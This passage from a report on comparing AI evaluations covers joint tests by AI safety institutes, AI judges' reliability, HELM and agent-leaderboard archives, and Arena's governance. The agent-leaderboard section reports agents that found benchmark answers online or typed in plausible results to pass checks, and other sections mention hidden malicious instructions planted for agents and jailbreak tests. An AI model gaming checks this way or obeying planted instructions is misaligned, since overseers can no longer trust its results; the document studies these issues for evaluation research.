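On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score. The institutes exchanged code and stored answers, read the answers together and found two causes unrelated to mathematics. Their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore and the US, which had used the same eight examples, were 0.2 points apart. The UK, which had used different examples, was still 1.6 points below the US, so the choice of examples may also have had a small effect.

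SQuAD2.0 includes questions that the given text does not answer, to check whether the model makes something up. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "in Paris", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Telling the model to copy only the exact phrase can therefore raise its score without improving its reading.

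The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this benchmark. The British and Singaporean prompts were basic. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving its prompts. Its score for the same model was 9.4 points higher than the British one. When the American institute tested o1 on hacking tasks a month later, o1 led the best reference models by about as much.

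Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages

The second exercise tested models in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes its main part. Singapore gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members of the network supplied more than 6,000 new translations. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable. Institutes with speakers of the language then checked the responses by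 hand, and the results used the human verdicts. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether the hardware and software that run a model affect its results.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which score belongs to which. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. Both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

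These differences between languages come partly from the translations and the annotators. One prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". Another prompt, about *The Waste Land*, was supposed to test respect for copyright. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

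The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The disagreements most often involved responses that opened with a warning and then helped anyway, where the judge accepted the warning as enough.

A judge can agree with humans on most answers and still miss many of the unacceptable ones. Japan published counts for the largest set of prompts, which contained no jailbreaks. The judge and the humans disagreed about the acceptability of 59 of the 800 answers (400 from each model), or 7%. In all 59 cases, the judge had passed an answer that the humans found unacceptable. The humans found 111 unacceptable answers in total, so the judge missed more than half of them.

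The judge's errors also skewed the comparison between the models. The humans accepted 80% of one model's answers and 92.5% of the other's, while the judge accepted 90% and 97%. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported a gap of 7.5 points instead of nearly 13.

The human annotators were also an imperfect standard. Those in Japan could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the same reviewer sometimes gave a different verdict on a second reading.

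A smaller part of the exercise tested hacking, with Mistral Large as the only model. The UK ran Cybench and a French benchmark, and Japan and Korea supplied translations. After the trouble in November, members agreed on the prompts before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made it faster to review the results.

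### Agents and their settings

The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States is not listed among them, although they used its version of Cybench. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or website with hidden malicious instructions. Some innocent tasks were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. Two AI judges and human annotators assessed each agent's whole sequence of steps. This time, the organisers kept the AI judges' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid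 influencing the human annotators. France and Korea also ran their own variations.

Averaged over the languages, the larger agent passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%. The judges were less reliable than in the earlier exercise on simple questions and answers, though the models and tasks had also changed. One judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

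The UK led the part on hacking. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and on 79 easier ones from the InterCode benchmark. They started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.7. Then they changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and Korea helped to analyse the results. This goes a step beyond an interlaboratory comparison by looking for the differences in method that could make testers disagree.

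Several settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Changing the prompt had no significant effect on success, and neither did removing one tool, since an agent without its Python tool could run Python from the command line. Doubling the token limit also produced almost no extra successes. Although Model E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, it mostly used the additional tokens unproductively.

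The number of attempts matters more. On about half of the InterCode tasks (39 of 79 for Model E and 45 for Model F), the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so its Pass@10 would be much higher than its Pass@1. Repeating the tests reduced the uncertainty in the average success rate up to about five attempts, but further attempts reduced it little.

Seah and colleagues contradict themselves on the effect of temperature. In their statistical analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F did not. On InterCode, Model E's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings. But in their list of key findings, they write that Model F got worse, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. The detailed analysis is more credible because it includes the figures, so they probably swapped the letters in the key findings.

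Even the correct version may not describe a difference between the models, because the testers had used two other settings to restrict Model F to its more likely words and had left Model E almost unrestricted. In the fraud and leak tests, Korea varied the temperature of a different model from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect.

Comparing testers does not reveal a fault that they all share. One InterCode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake ruined four out of ten attempts. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Several institutes could have run these tasks and agreed on a score that was too low. The staff found the faults by searching and reading the stored transcripts. They saw signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode attempts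 and 40% of Model F's, so the faults may also have distorted the comparison between the models.

### Method before results

Seah and colleagues write that test results and model capabilities "are not the primary focus". The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim as "improving testing methods, not ranking models". This priority makes sense because the institutes had not yet settled what counts as a good result. An agent that failed an innocent task for technical reasons also failed the safety test, so the pass rate reflects both safety and skill. The Canadian team found that hidden malicious instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English. It suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

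The report therefore supports only cautious comparisons between models. The fraud and leak results come from a single run per model and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the standard error is about 4 points, so a gap of several points between two languages may be due to chance. Because the report uses code letters instead of model names, readers also can't compare the scores with other results for the same models.

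The report is more useful for planning a comparison, because it gives a rough idea of which settings to fix and which matter less. Even this guidance may not apply to stronger models. Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable agent might benefit from a larger token budget, in which case a low limit would hide part of its ability.

### Korea and Singapore test the same agents

The most striking disagreement between testers comes from an exercise with only two members. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) describes how the Korean and Singaporean institutes gave three models the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios, such as handling a refund or enrolling a new employee. The institutes tested whether the agent would do the job without leaking data through carelessness, with no attacker involved. Each institute ran every scenario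 ten times with every model, for a total of 660 runs. An AI judge checked each run against a list of 5 to 15 conditions, such as whether an email disclosed a password.

These are the shares of runs that met every condition for both correctness and safety:

| Model | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C | 2.1% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Korea's score for Model A is lower than Singapore's for Model B. If Korea had tested only Model A and Singapore only Model B, a reader comparing the two scores would have picked the model that both institutes found worse.

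The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and scaffolds. The judge is a less likely cause, because it disagreed with human reviewers about equally often in both places (6% and 7% of correctness checks, and 18% of safety checks).

The strict scoring rule made the gap look larger. Taking correctness and safety together, Model A met about 85% of the individual conditions in Singapore and 76% in Korea. If a run had ten conditions, roughly the actual number, and the agent met each one independently, the share of perfect runs would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, in Singapore and 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, in Korea. A nine-point difference on individual conditions would become a threefold difference in perfect runs. The real conditions are not independent, but the calculation shows why all-or-nothing scores are so sensitive to small differences between testers.

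A score can also be uninformative when a model is too weak for the test. In Korea, 82% of the safety conditions for Model C were never reached because the agent failed before it could leak anything. Its safety score of 60% is based on just 47 conditions, so its similarity to Singapore's score of 64% is very weak evidence that the two tests agree.

### A new name and a first guide

By then, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK had taken over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, members agree that others should in principle be able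 to repeat an evaluation, but leave open how much information testers should share.

The network released its first common guide at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) (the abbreviation stands for the network's new name) turns many lessons of the exercises into rules. Testers should:

- keep the full inputs and outputs, and record the model version, the provider and all settings;
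- check AI judges against human verdicts on a sample of answers;
- adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another.

The guide also addresses a problem US AISI and UK AISI faced in 2024, when they fitted their scaffolds to the model under test. Under the guide, testers comparing models must always score them the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find the best each model can do.

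This is sound advice, but it would not have prevented the disagreement between Korea and Singapore. The guide leaves out tests of agents, referring readers to other documents instead. It also lets testers choose their own benchmarks, so two institutes could follow every rule and still produce results that can't be compared. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guides will focus particularly on agents. All three joint exercises date from the network's first eight months, and there appears to have been no fourth by the Seoul meeting.

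### Tasks, data, schedule and developers

The network has done better at using common tasks than the American and British institutes did in their pre-deployment tests. In each exercise, at least two institutes worked from the same tasks, and in the third they began from an agreed baseline. But the network has no fixed core like CMIP's DECK. Only Cybench appears in more than one exercise, and its conditions changed from a limit of 100 messages at temperature 1 to 2.5 million tokens at temperature 0.7.

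The network's record on open data is mixed. Most of the tasks come from public benchmarks. Singapore has put the translated prompts of the second exercise in a public repository and has released its scenarios and testing software from the exercise with Korea. A laboratory outside the network can repeat the November 2024 test of Llama and see whether it gets 96%, but it cannot repeat the July 2025 exercise because the models are identified only by code letters.

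The timing of the exercises followed the diplomatic calendar more than the needs of measurement. The first exercise came out at the network's launch, and the second on the day a summit on AI opened in Paris. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the third came out alongside a meeting in Vancouver. Each exercise had a new subject and new models, so they are three pilots rather than a planned series of rounds.

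No developer is listed as a participant in any of the exercises, whereas in CMIP the modelling centres run the experiments themselves. This is mostly an advantage for comparing testers, because a model that anyone can download stays the same from one institute to the next, and no company can withdraw access or delay publication. The absence of developers would become a limitation if the network fixed one set-up and ran the leading models through it, as CMIP does. The institutes could pay for access to models already on sale, but they would need the developers' help for anything more.

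## Archived outputs: HELM and other public records of test runs

The members of the international network have yet to settle how much information testers should share. Some testers publish a single percentage, and others publish every word the model wrote. It helps to distinguish four levels of record:

| Record | Contents | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | One average per model | Which model did better on average |
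| Item-level results | The outcome of each model on each task | Which tasks separate the models, whether a gap may be due to chance, what the average would be without a faulty task |
| Full transcripts | Everything the model received and everything it wrote or did | Whether the grading was right, why a model failed, whether it cheated |
| Transcripts with code and settings | Also the scaffold, the grader and the exact model version | Whether a repeat gives the same result, how a new model does under the same conditions |

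For example, one task in the network's third exercise needed a file that the agent could not reach. Nobody could have told from the average scores that the task was broken. Item-level results would show no successes on it, but a very hard task could produce the same result. The transcripts would show the agent trying and failing to fetch the file. With the code as well, an outsider could supply the file and run the task again.

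CMIP's archive holds the models' output, so it corresponds most closely to full transcripts. Dunne and colleagues write that public access to it has let climate researchers explore ideas without designing their own experiments or running simulations in-house. They list its uses as comparing models, answering basic scientific questions, exploring possible futures and assessing policy. The protocol and the forcing files are public too, but repeating a run also requires the centre's model and a very large computer. CMIP's record is less complete than a transcript because climate centres save only a selection of variables, whereas an AI tester can easily store the whole text.

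### The design of HELM

The best-known public archive of AI test runs is HELM, from the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* because each developer was testing its own model in its own way, as climate modelling groups had before AMIP. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test dataset in common. Even when two developers used the same dataset, one might first train its model on similar questions while the other only prompted its model.

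HELM starts from a grid. The rows are scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. The columns are seven kinds of metric:

- accuracy;
- calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness, for example to typing errors;
- fairness, for example when the same text is in another dialect;
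- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

With 16 core scenarios, the grid has 112 cells, and Liang and colleagues could measure 98 of them. They added 26 scenarios on narrower subjects such as disinformation and copyright, and tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Before HELM, the average model had results for 17.9% of the core scenarios, counting every published study they could find. HELM raised this to 96%, and technical problems with particular models accounted for the remaining 4%.

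Using several metrics on the same scenario revealed weaknesses that accuracy alone would not have shown. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%. When the testers made small changes to the text, such as adding typing errors, its accuracy fell to 38.9%.

Every model received the same simple prompts with five worked examples. Details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. Liang and colleagues knew that cleverer prompts would raise scores and that theirs would suit some models better than others. They chose plain prompts partly to encourage developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language.

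The HELM evaluation took 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries. Fees for the commercial models came to $38,001, and the open models used about 19,500 GPU hours. Liang and colleagues released every prompt and response, along with the software. HELM was therefore a common experiment with a complete public record, unlike any of the government exercises of 2024 and 2025.

### Two scores for the same model

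HELM also made it possible to check developers' own figures. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and for several years nearly every developer quoted a score on it. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, ran the full test on 25 models and set their results beside the developers' figures. The two were often close, but they differed by up to five points:

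| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 68.9 | 69.5 |

In the full list, all eight closed models scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored an average of half a point higher than reported. Mai and Liang do not discuss this pattern.

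One possible explanation is that developers of closed models chose favorable test conditions. Google, for example, compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 after giving Gemini a more elaborate method of answering, which raised its score from 83.7% to 90.04%. OpenAI and Google also ran some of their tests on private versions of their models. But HELM's prompts may also have put the closed models at a disadvantage. Their worked examples suit models that simply continue a text, as Llama 2 does. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences instead of a single letter, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to prevent this.

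When the American, British and Singaporean institutes got different mathematics scores for Llama in 2024, they found the cause by exchanging stored answers. Mai and Liang could not do this for the gap between HELM's scores and developers' own figures. Anyone can read GPT-4's answers in HELM, but the prompts and answers behind most developers' figures are private, so the cause of the gap can only be guessed.

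### HELM since 2022

The original HELM design was too demanding to maintain, so Stanford's *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) cut it to ten scenarios and measured only accuracy. Some of the cuts saved money. It dropped the tests of robustness and fairness because their results had closely followed accuracy. It dropped calibration because the developers of many newer commercial models no longer disclosed the probabilities needed to calculate it, and an outside tester can archive only what the developer's service returns.

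HELM Lite ranked models by their mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the scenarios. If Stanford added a very weak model, nearly every other model's win rate would rise, though none had improved. Readers who dislike the measure can calculate another from the published predictions. They can also check how often a model lost points for the format of its answers. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it followed instructions less well, and HELM Lite sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong because the response was too wordy.

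Later suites listed in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* cover safety, long documents, images, audio, medicine, finance and many other subjects. One of the last, *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), combined seven existing benchmarks and again published all requests and responses. It left out every model whose step-by-step "thinking" could not be switched off, which makes the ranking less useful as a guide to the strongest models. A model from Arabic.AI, which helped to produce the leaderboard, came first. The public record is especially valuable here because sceptics can read that model's answers.

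In June 2026, a correction to HELM Arabic fixed a bug that had left out the passage the model was supposed to read before answering some questions in two of the benchmarks. The fix changed some scores only slightly, so the original scores would not have made anyone suspicious, but a reader who opened the stored prompts could have seen that the passage was missing.

HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026 and that its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The code and existing results will stay available, but the policy warns that tests may break as companies change their services or withdraw old models. Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it again, even if the test code still works, and the transcripts are the only evidence left of how the model behaved.

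### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HELM mostly records a question and an answer. An agent may search the web, run programs and correct its own mistakes for hundreds of thousands of tokens before it finishes, and two agents with the same score may have worked very differently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterpart to HELM for agents. The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and the team published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens.

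At about four characters per token, that is roughly ten gigabytes of text. CMIP6 holds more than a million times as much. Storage costs therefore don't justify withholding the transcripts of AI tests. Running the tests is expensive enough to be a reason to do fewer of them. Kapoor and colleagues left out one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost $20,000, half the cost of all their other runs combined.

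To find behaviour that the scores did not show, the researchers then examined 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a program that uses AI models to search transcripts for patterns the researchers describe. Some agents had succeeded without doing the assigned work. In eight cases, agents meant to research a question on the web found the benchmark's own answers in a public dataset or a scientific paper. Other agents, asked to write or run scientific programs, typed in a plausible result to pass the check.

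The failures were just as mixed. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway. One benchmark told agents not to guess, so some cautious models gave no answer even when they had found the right information. The scores also don't reflect how bad a failure was, so an agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card gets the same score as one that declines to book it.

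Kapoor and colleagues also found in the logs that the official scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave the model worked examples that included actual questions from the test. They had already paid for the runs by then, and they discarded the results. Anyone who had used the same scaffold and looked only at the average would have seen a good score and no reason to doubt it.

The researchers read a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged to check how often it was right, but this does not show how many cases it missed. In the network's tests of Japanese, an AI judge missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. The true number of shortcuts may therefore be higher. Because the logs are public, other people can search them again with better tools.

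Repeating the runs would be harder, because a tester could use the published code and settings correctly and still measure a different model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind a product name without notice, and that resellers may offer a compressed version under the same name.

### New results from old answers

Climate scientists keep finding new uses for old CMIP data, and item-level results from AI tests have begun to serve the same purpose. Stanford CRFM reanalysed results from five HELM leaderboards, covering 183 models and more than 78,000 questions, with a method from educational testing called the Rasch model. It gives each AI model an ability (θ) and each question a difficulty (b), and it assumes that:

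probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. A computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

To check the method, the researchers hid some of the answers and predicted whether each was correct. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one from the hidden set, the formula gives the correct one the higher probability about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good for such a simple formula, but it also shows that models have particular strengths and weaknesses that a single ability score cannot capture.

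When all models answer the same questions, the Rasch model adds little, since it ranks them exactly as their average scores do. It is more useful for comparing models that answered different questions. It also shortens tests, because a tester can choose the questions most informative about a given model. On one dataset, questions chosen this way gave a much more accurate estimate for Llama 3.1 8B than the same number of random questions.

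This kind of analysis might have helped with o1's hacking results, where the American and British institutes had no common scale of difficulty. Several models attempted both sets of tasks, so their results on each task could have linked the two sets, at least roughly. Outsiders could not try this without UK AISI's results for each task.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses item-level results to distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of the same kind. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 45 out of 100 questions right. Its accuracy on this benchmark is exactly 45%, but as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, 45% has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 99), or 5 percentage points. Readers can't judge a three-point gap between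 scores unless the tester says which kind of accuracy is being reported.

Keller and colleagues applied a more flexible relative of the Rasch model to the results of 22 leading AI models on three popular benchmarks. Their method estimated accuracy on similar questions with less uncertainty than simpler methods. It also estimated how hard each question was and how much each source contributed to the variation in the results. These estimates cannot be made from the models' average scores alone.

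### What governments and developers publish

In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI published more than a headline score but much less than HELM. US AISI gave results for each Cybench task and described its main settings, including the 180-second limit on each command. It had also changed the public version of Cybench and repaired some of the tasks, so an outsider would need the modified code to repeat the test exactly.

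US AISI showed the transcripts to its own hacking experts and to experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who read them and commented on how realistic the tasks were and what the models did well or badly. Readers of the report have to rely on these experts' judgement.

UK AISI published only averages by level of difficulty for its own hacking tasks, most of them private. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticised an earlier British publication for the more basic omission of not naming the five models whose results it gave. They also complained that nobody could corroborate the results of private testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which examine models for developers before release. The complaint is fair, although a full record would have required the developers' consent.

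HELM Safety tested 24 models on five public safety benchmarks and published the transcripts. An earlier survey had counted 102 safety benchmarks, of which developers and others had used only 12 to test the most advanced models. Kaiyom and colleagues, who ran the HELM Safety tests, stress that a good score does not mean that a model is safe. The tests also did not cover most of the dangers that governments investigate before a release.

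Developers have often published the least detailed records. Mai and Liang found that many described their prompts in too little detail for anyone to recreate the test. Stanford CRFM had the same problem in 2025 when it compared models on very long documents. Google had used an internal version of one test that outsiders could not obtain, and Meta had not said which version of another it used. Developers do keep transcripts, and OpenAI's staff reread theirs to correct the grading when they tested Claude.

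The records compare as follows:

| Test | Most detailed public record |
|---|---|
| HELM | Transcripts with code and settings |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Transcripts with code and settings |
| US AISI's hacking test of o1 | Item-level results and the main settings |
| UK AISI's hacking test of o1 | Averages by level of difficulty |
| Developers' MMLU tests | Usually a headline score |

The most open records come from tests of products already on the market, and these tests mostly use public questions. Outsiders can check much less of the pre-deployment testing, which may influence whether a company releases a dangerous model.

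### Do open archives leak?

Testers have good reason to withhold material. Public test questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained "cheating" models on the test questions of all ten HELM Lite scenarios, then evaluated them by HELM's usual procedure. In 2022, Liang and colleagues had warned that they knew little about how many of the models they evaluated had seen the test questions.

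But the cheating did not depend on HELM's archive, because the ten test sets were already public and HELM's transcripts added only other models' answers. The objection is much stronger for private tasks, such as UK AISI's, because a single published transcript would reveal the task. CMIP does not have this problem because its main experiments have no right answers.

Transcripts can also contain dangerous material. Kaiyom and colleagues put a content warning on theirs, which include offensive remarks and an email persuading strangers to send money. Publishing these did little harm, since the requests were public and anyone could have sent them to the same models. Publishing a transcript in which a model without safeguards explains how to make a weapon could do more harm, as could publishing a working jailbreak, such as the one UK AISI developed against Claude.

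The tester could delay the release until it has retired the tasks. This protects the tasks while they are in use, but a programme that repeats a core set in every round, as CMIP does with its core experiments, would never retire its most important ones. It could publish and replace a few tasks after each round, as long as enough old ones remained to compare results between rounds. Delay also works for some dangerous material, such as an attack on a software flaw that the maker has since repaired, but not for instructions for a biological weapon, which would still be dangerous years later.

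Testers usually send their questions to a closed model through the developer's service, so the developer may be able to see questions that are kept from the public. Scale AI, a company that runs several leaderboards, deals with this by listing a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. This rule removes most of the benefit of a leak, but it also means that the developer's next model cannot be scored on the same prompts to show how much it has improved.

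Another solution is tiered access, which would give everyone item-level results and approved researchers the transcripts. CMIP restricted access to its output before CMIP3. The o1 test also had two tiers, though everyone in the upper tier worked for the American government. University researchers could join that tier if they agreed not to copy the tasks. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who qualifies, and critics of the tester or the developer need a fair chance of being approved.

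Software can also provide some protection. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* reports that Stanford added encryption for the stored questions of GPQA, a difficult science test, and a way to black out parts of a model's output. The encryption probably helps most by preventing programs that collect web pages for training data from picking up the questions by accident. It would not stop a developer who had the key and was determined to cheat.

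The simplest option is to publish the results without the questions. A table could show that a model solved task 17, a cryptography task of medium difficulty, in three of ten attempts. Readers could use such a table to compare two models task by task, calculate a proper standard error or fit a Rasch model, and it would reveal almost nothing about the tasks themselves. NIST keeps test data sequestered in one of its programmes. UK AISI could have published a table like this for its private hacking tasks in 2024. The table would not have exposed problems such as leaked examples like those in TAU-bench or a wrongly used credit card. Somebody independent still has to read the transcripts to find those.

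Testers therefore keep much more secret than the risk of leaks justifies. That risk is a good reason to restrict private questions, working jailbreaks and dangerous answers, but a poor one for withholding item-level results, or transcripts of a model already on sale, such as GPT-4o, attempting Cybench's public tasks.

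## Neutral governance: who runs the public leaderboards

A complete transcript covers only a run that somebody chose to publish. If a developer tests 27 versions of a model and the public sees only the best score, readers can check all of that version's answers and still overrate it, so they also need to know who controls the leaderboard.

Three questions help to judge whether a leaderboard has neutral governance, in which no tested party controls the rules, access or publication:

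- Who writes the rules?
- Do the rules bind every entrant alike?
- Who decides which results the public sees?

CMIP does well on all three, because no single modelling centre controls its panel and every centre must publish its DECK results, even embarrassing ones.

Neutral governance is separate from both independent funding and technical competence. A tester can take fees from every developer and still hold them all to the same rules. A charity with no commercial income could still show one developer the questions in advance. Funding matters because money gives people a reason to bend the rules. An operator can also be competent without being neutral, for example by calculating accurate error bars for scores that a developer has hand-picked.

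### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the visitor didn't know which models were answering.

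A simple share of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength (b) and assumes that:

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^−(bᵢ − bⱼ))

This is the same formula as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a question. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A leads C by 2 and should beat it 88% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Arena reports strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

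The method works only if chains of battles link all the models and strength carries over from one opponent to the next, as it does for A, B and C. The results used must also be a fair sample of how each model performs. This last condition depends on the leaderboard's rules as much as on the statistics.

### From a university project to a company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The team turned it into a company in spring 2025 and promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". According to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, the team was already considering charging developers for evaluations.

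Arena launched a paid service for AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. By then it had raised $100 million from investors. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that it raised another $150 million in January 2026, in a round that the University of California's investment arm helped to lead. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that a third round in October brought in $200 million and valued the company at $3.1 billion.

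In June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, and was earning income at a rate of $100 million a year. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the chief executive described this income as based on consumption rather than recurring. Arena therefore has to keep winning orders, and some of its customers are the companies it ranks. This makes the rules more important than they were when Arena was a university project, though it is not evidence that Arena favours its customers.

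### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed criticism of those rules was *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, just as Arena was becoming a company. The researchers examined about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a sample of battles from the site to look for models that developers were testing privately under code names.

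"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private models from Meta on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 16 more on its image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, the startup Reka had one and university laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of these models, so they could test many and release the one that did best.

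The data were also unevenly distributed. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, but no Reka model ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena had practically stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

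More battles make a model's score more precise but don't by themselves raise it. They also give the developer more of the visitors' requests to train on. Singh and colleagues tested how much this could help by training versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests, and the version whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited, so the model had probably learned what suits this test rather than improved in general.

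The study has weaknesses. Its authors disclose that many of them work at Cohere, an AI developer that Arena ranks, and that they began to investigate after one of Cohere's models seemed to get too few battles. They asked private models who had made them, a method that TechCrunch points out isn't foolproof. But Sara Hooker, one of the senior authors, told TechCrunch that Arena had not disputed the findings when the team shared them.

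### Arena's reply

Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as it likes if there is capacity, and that large companies test more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that Arena did not reserve private testing for the largest companies. However, Cohere says it had never tested privately before this study and learned from talks with Arena in late 2024 that others were doing so.

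Arena also denied that the policy was secret, since it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. In the same reply, it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear.

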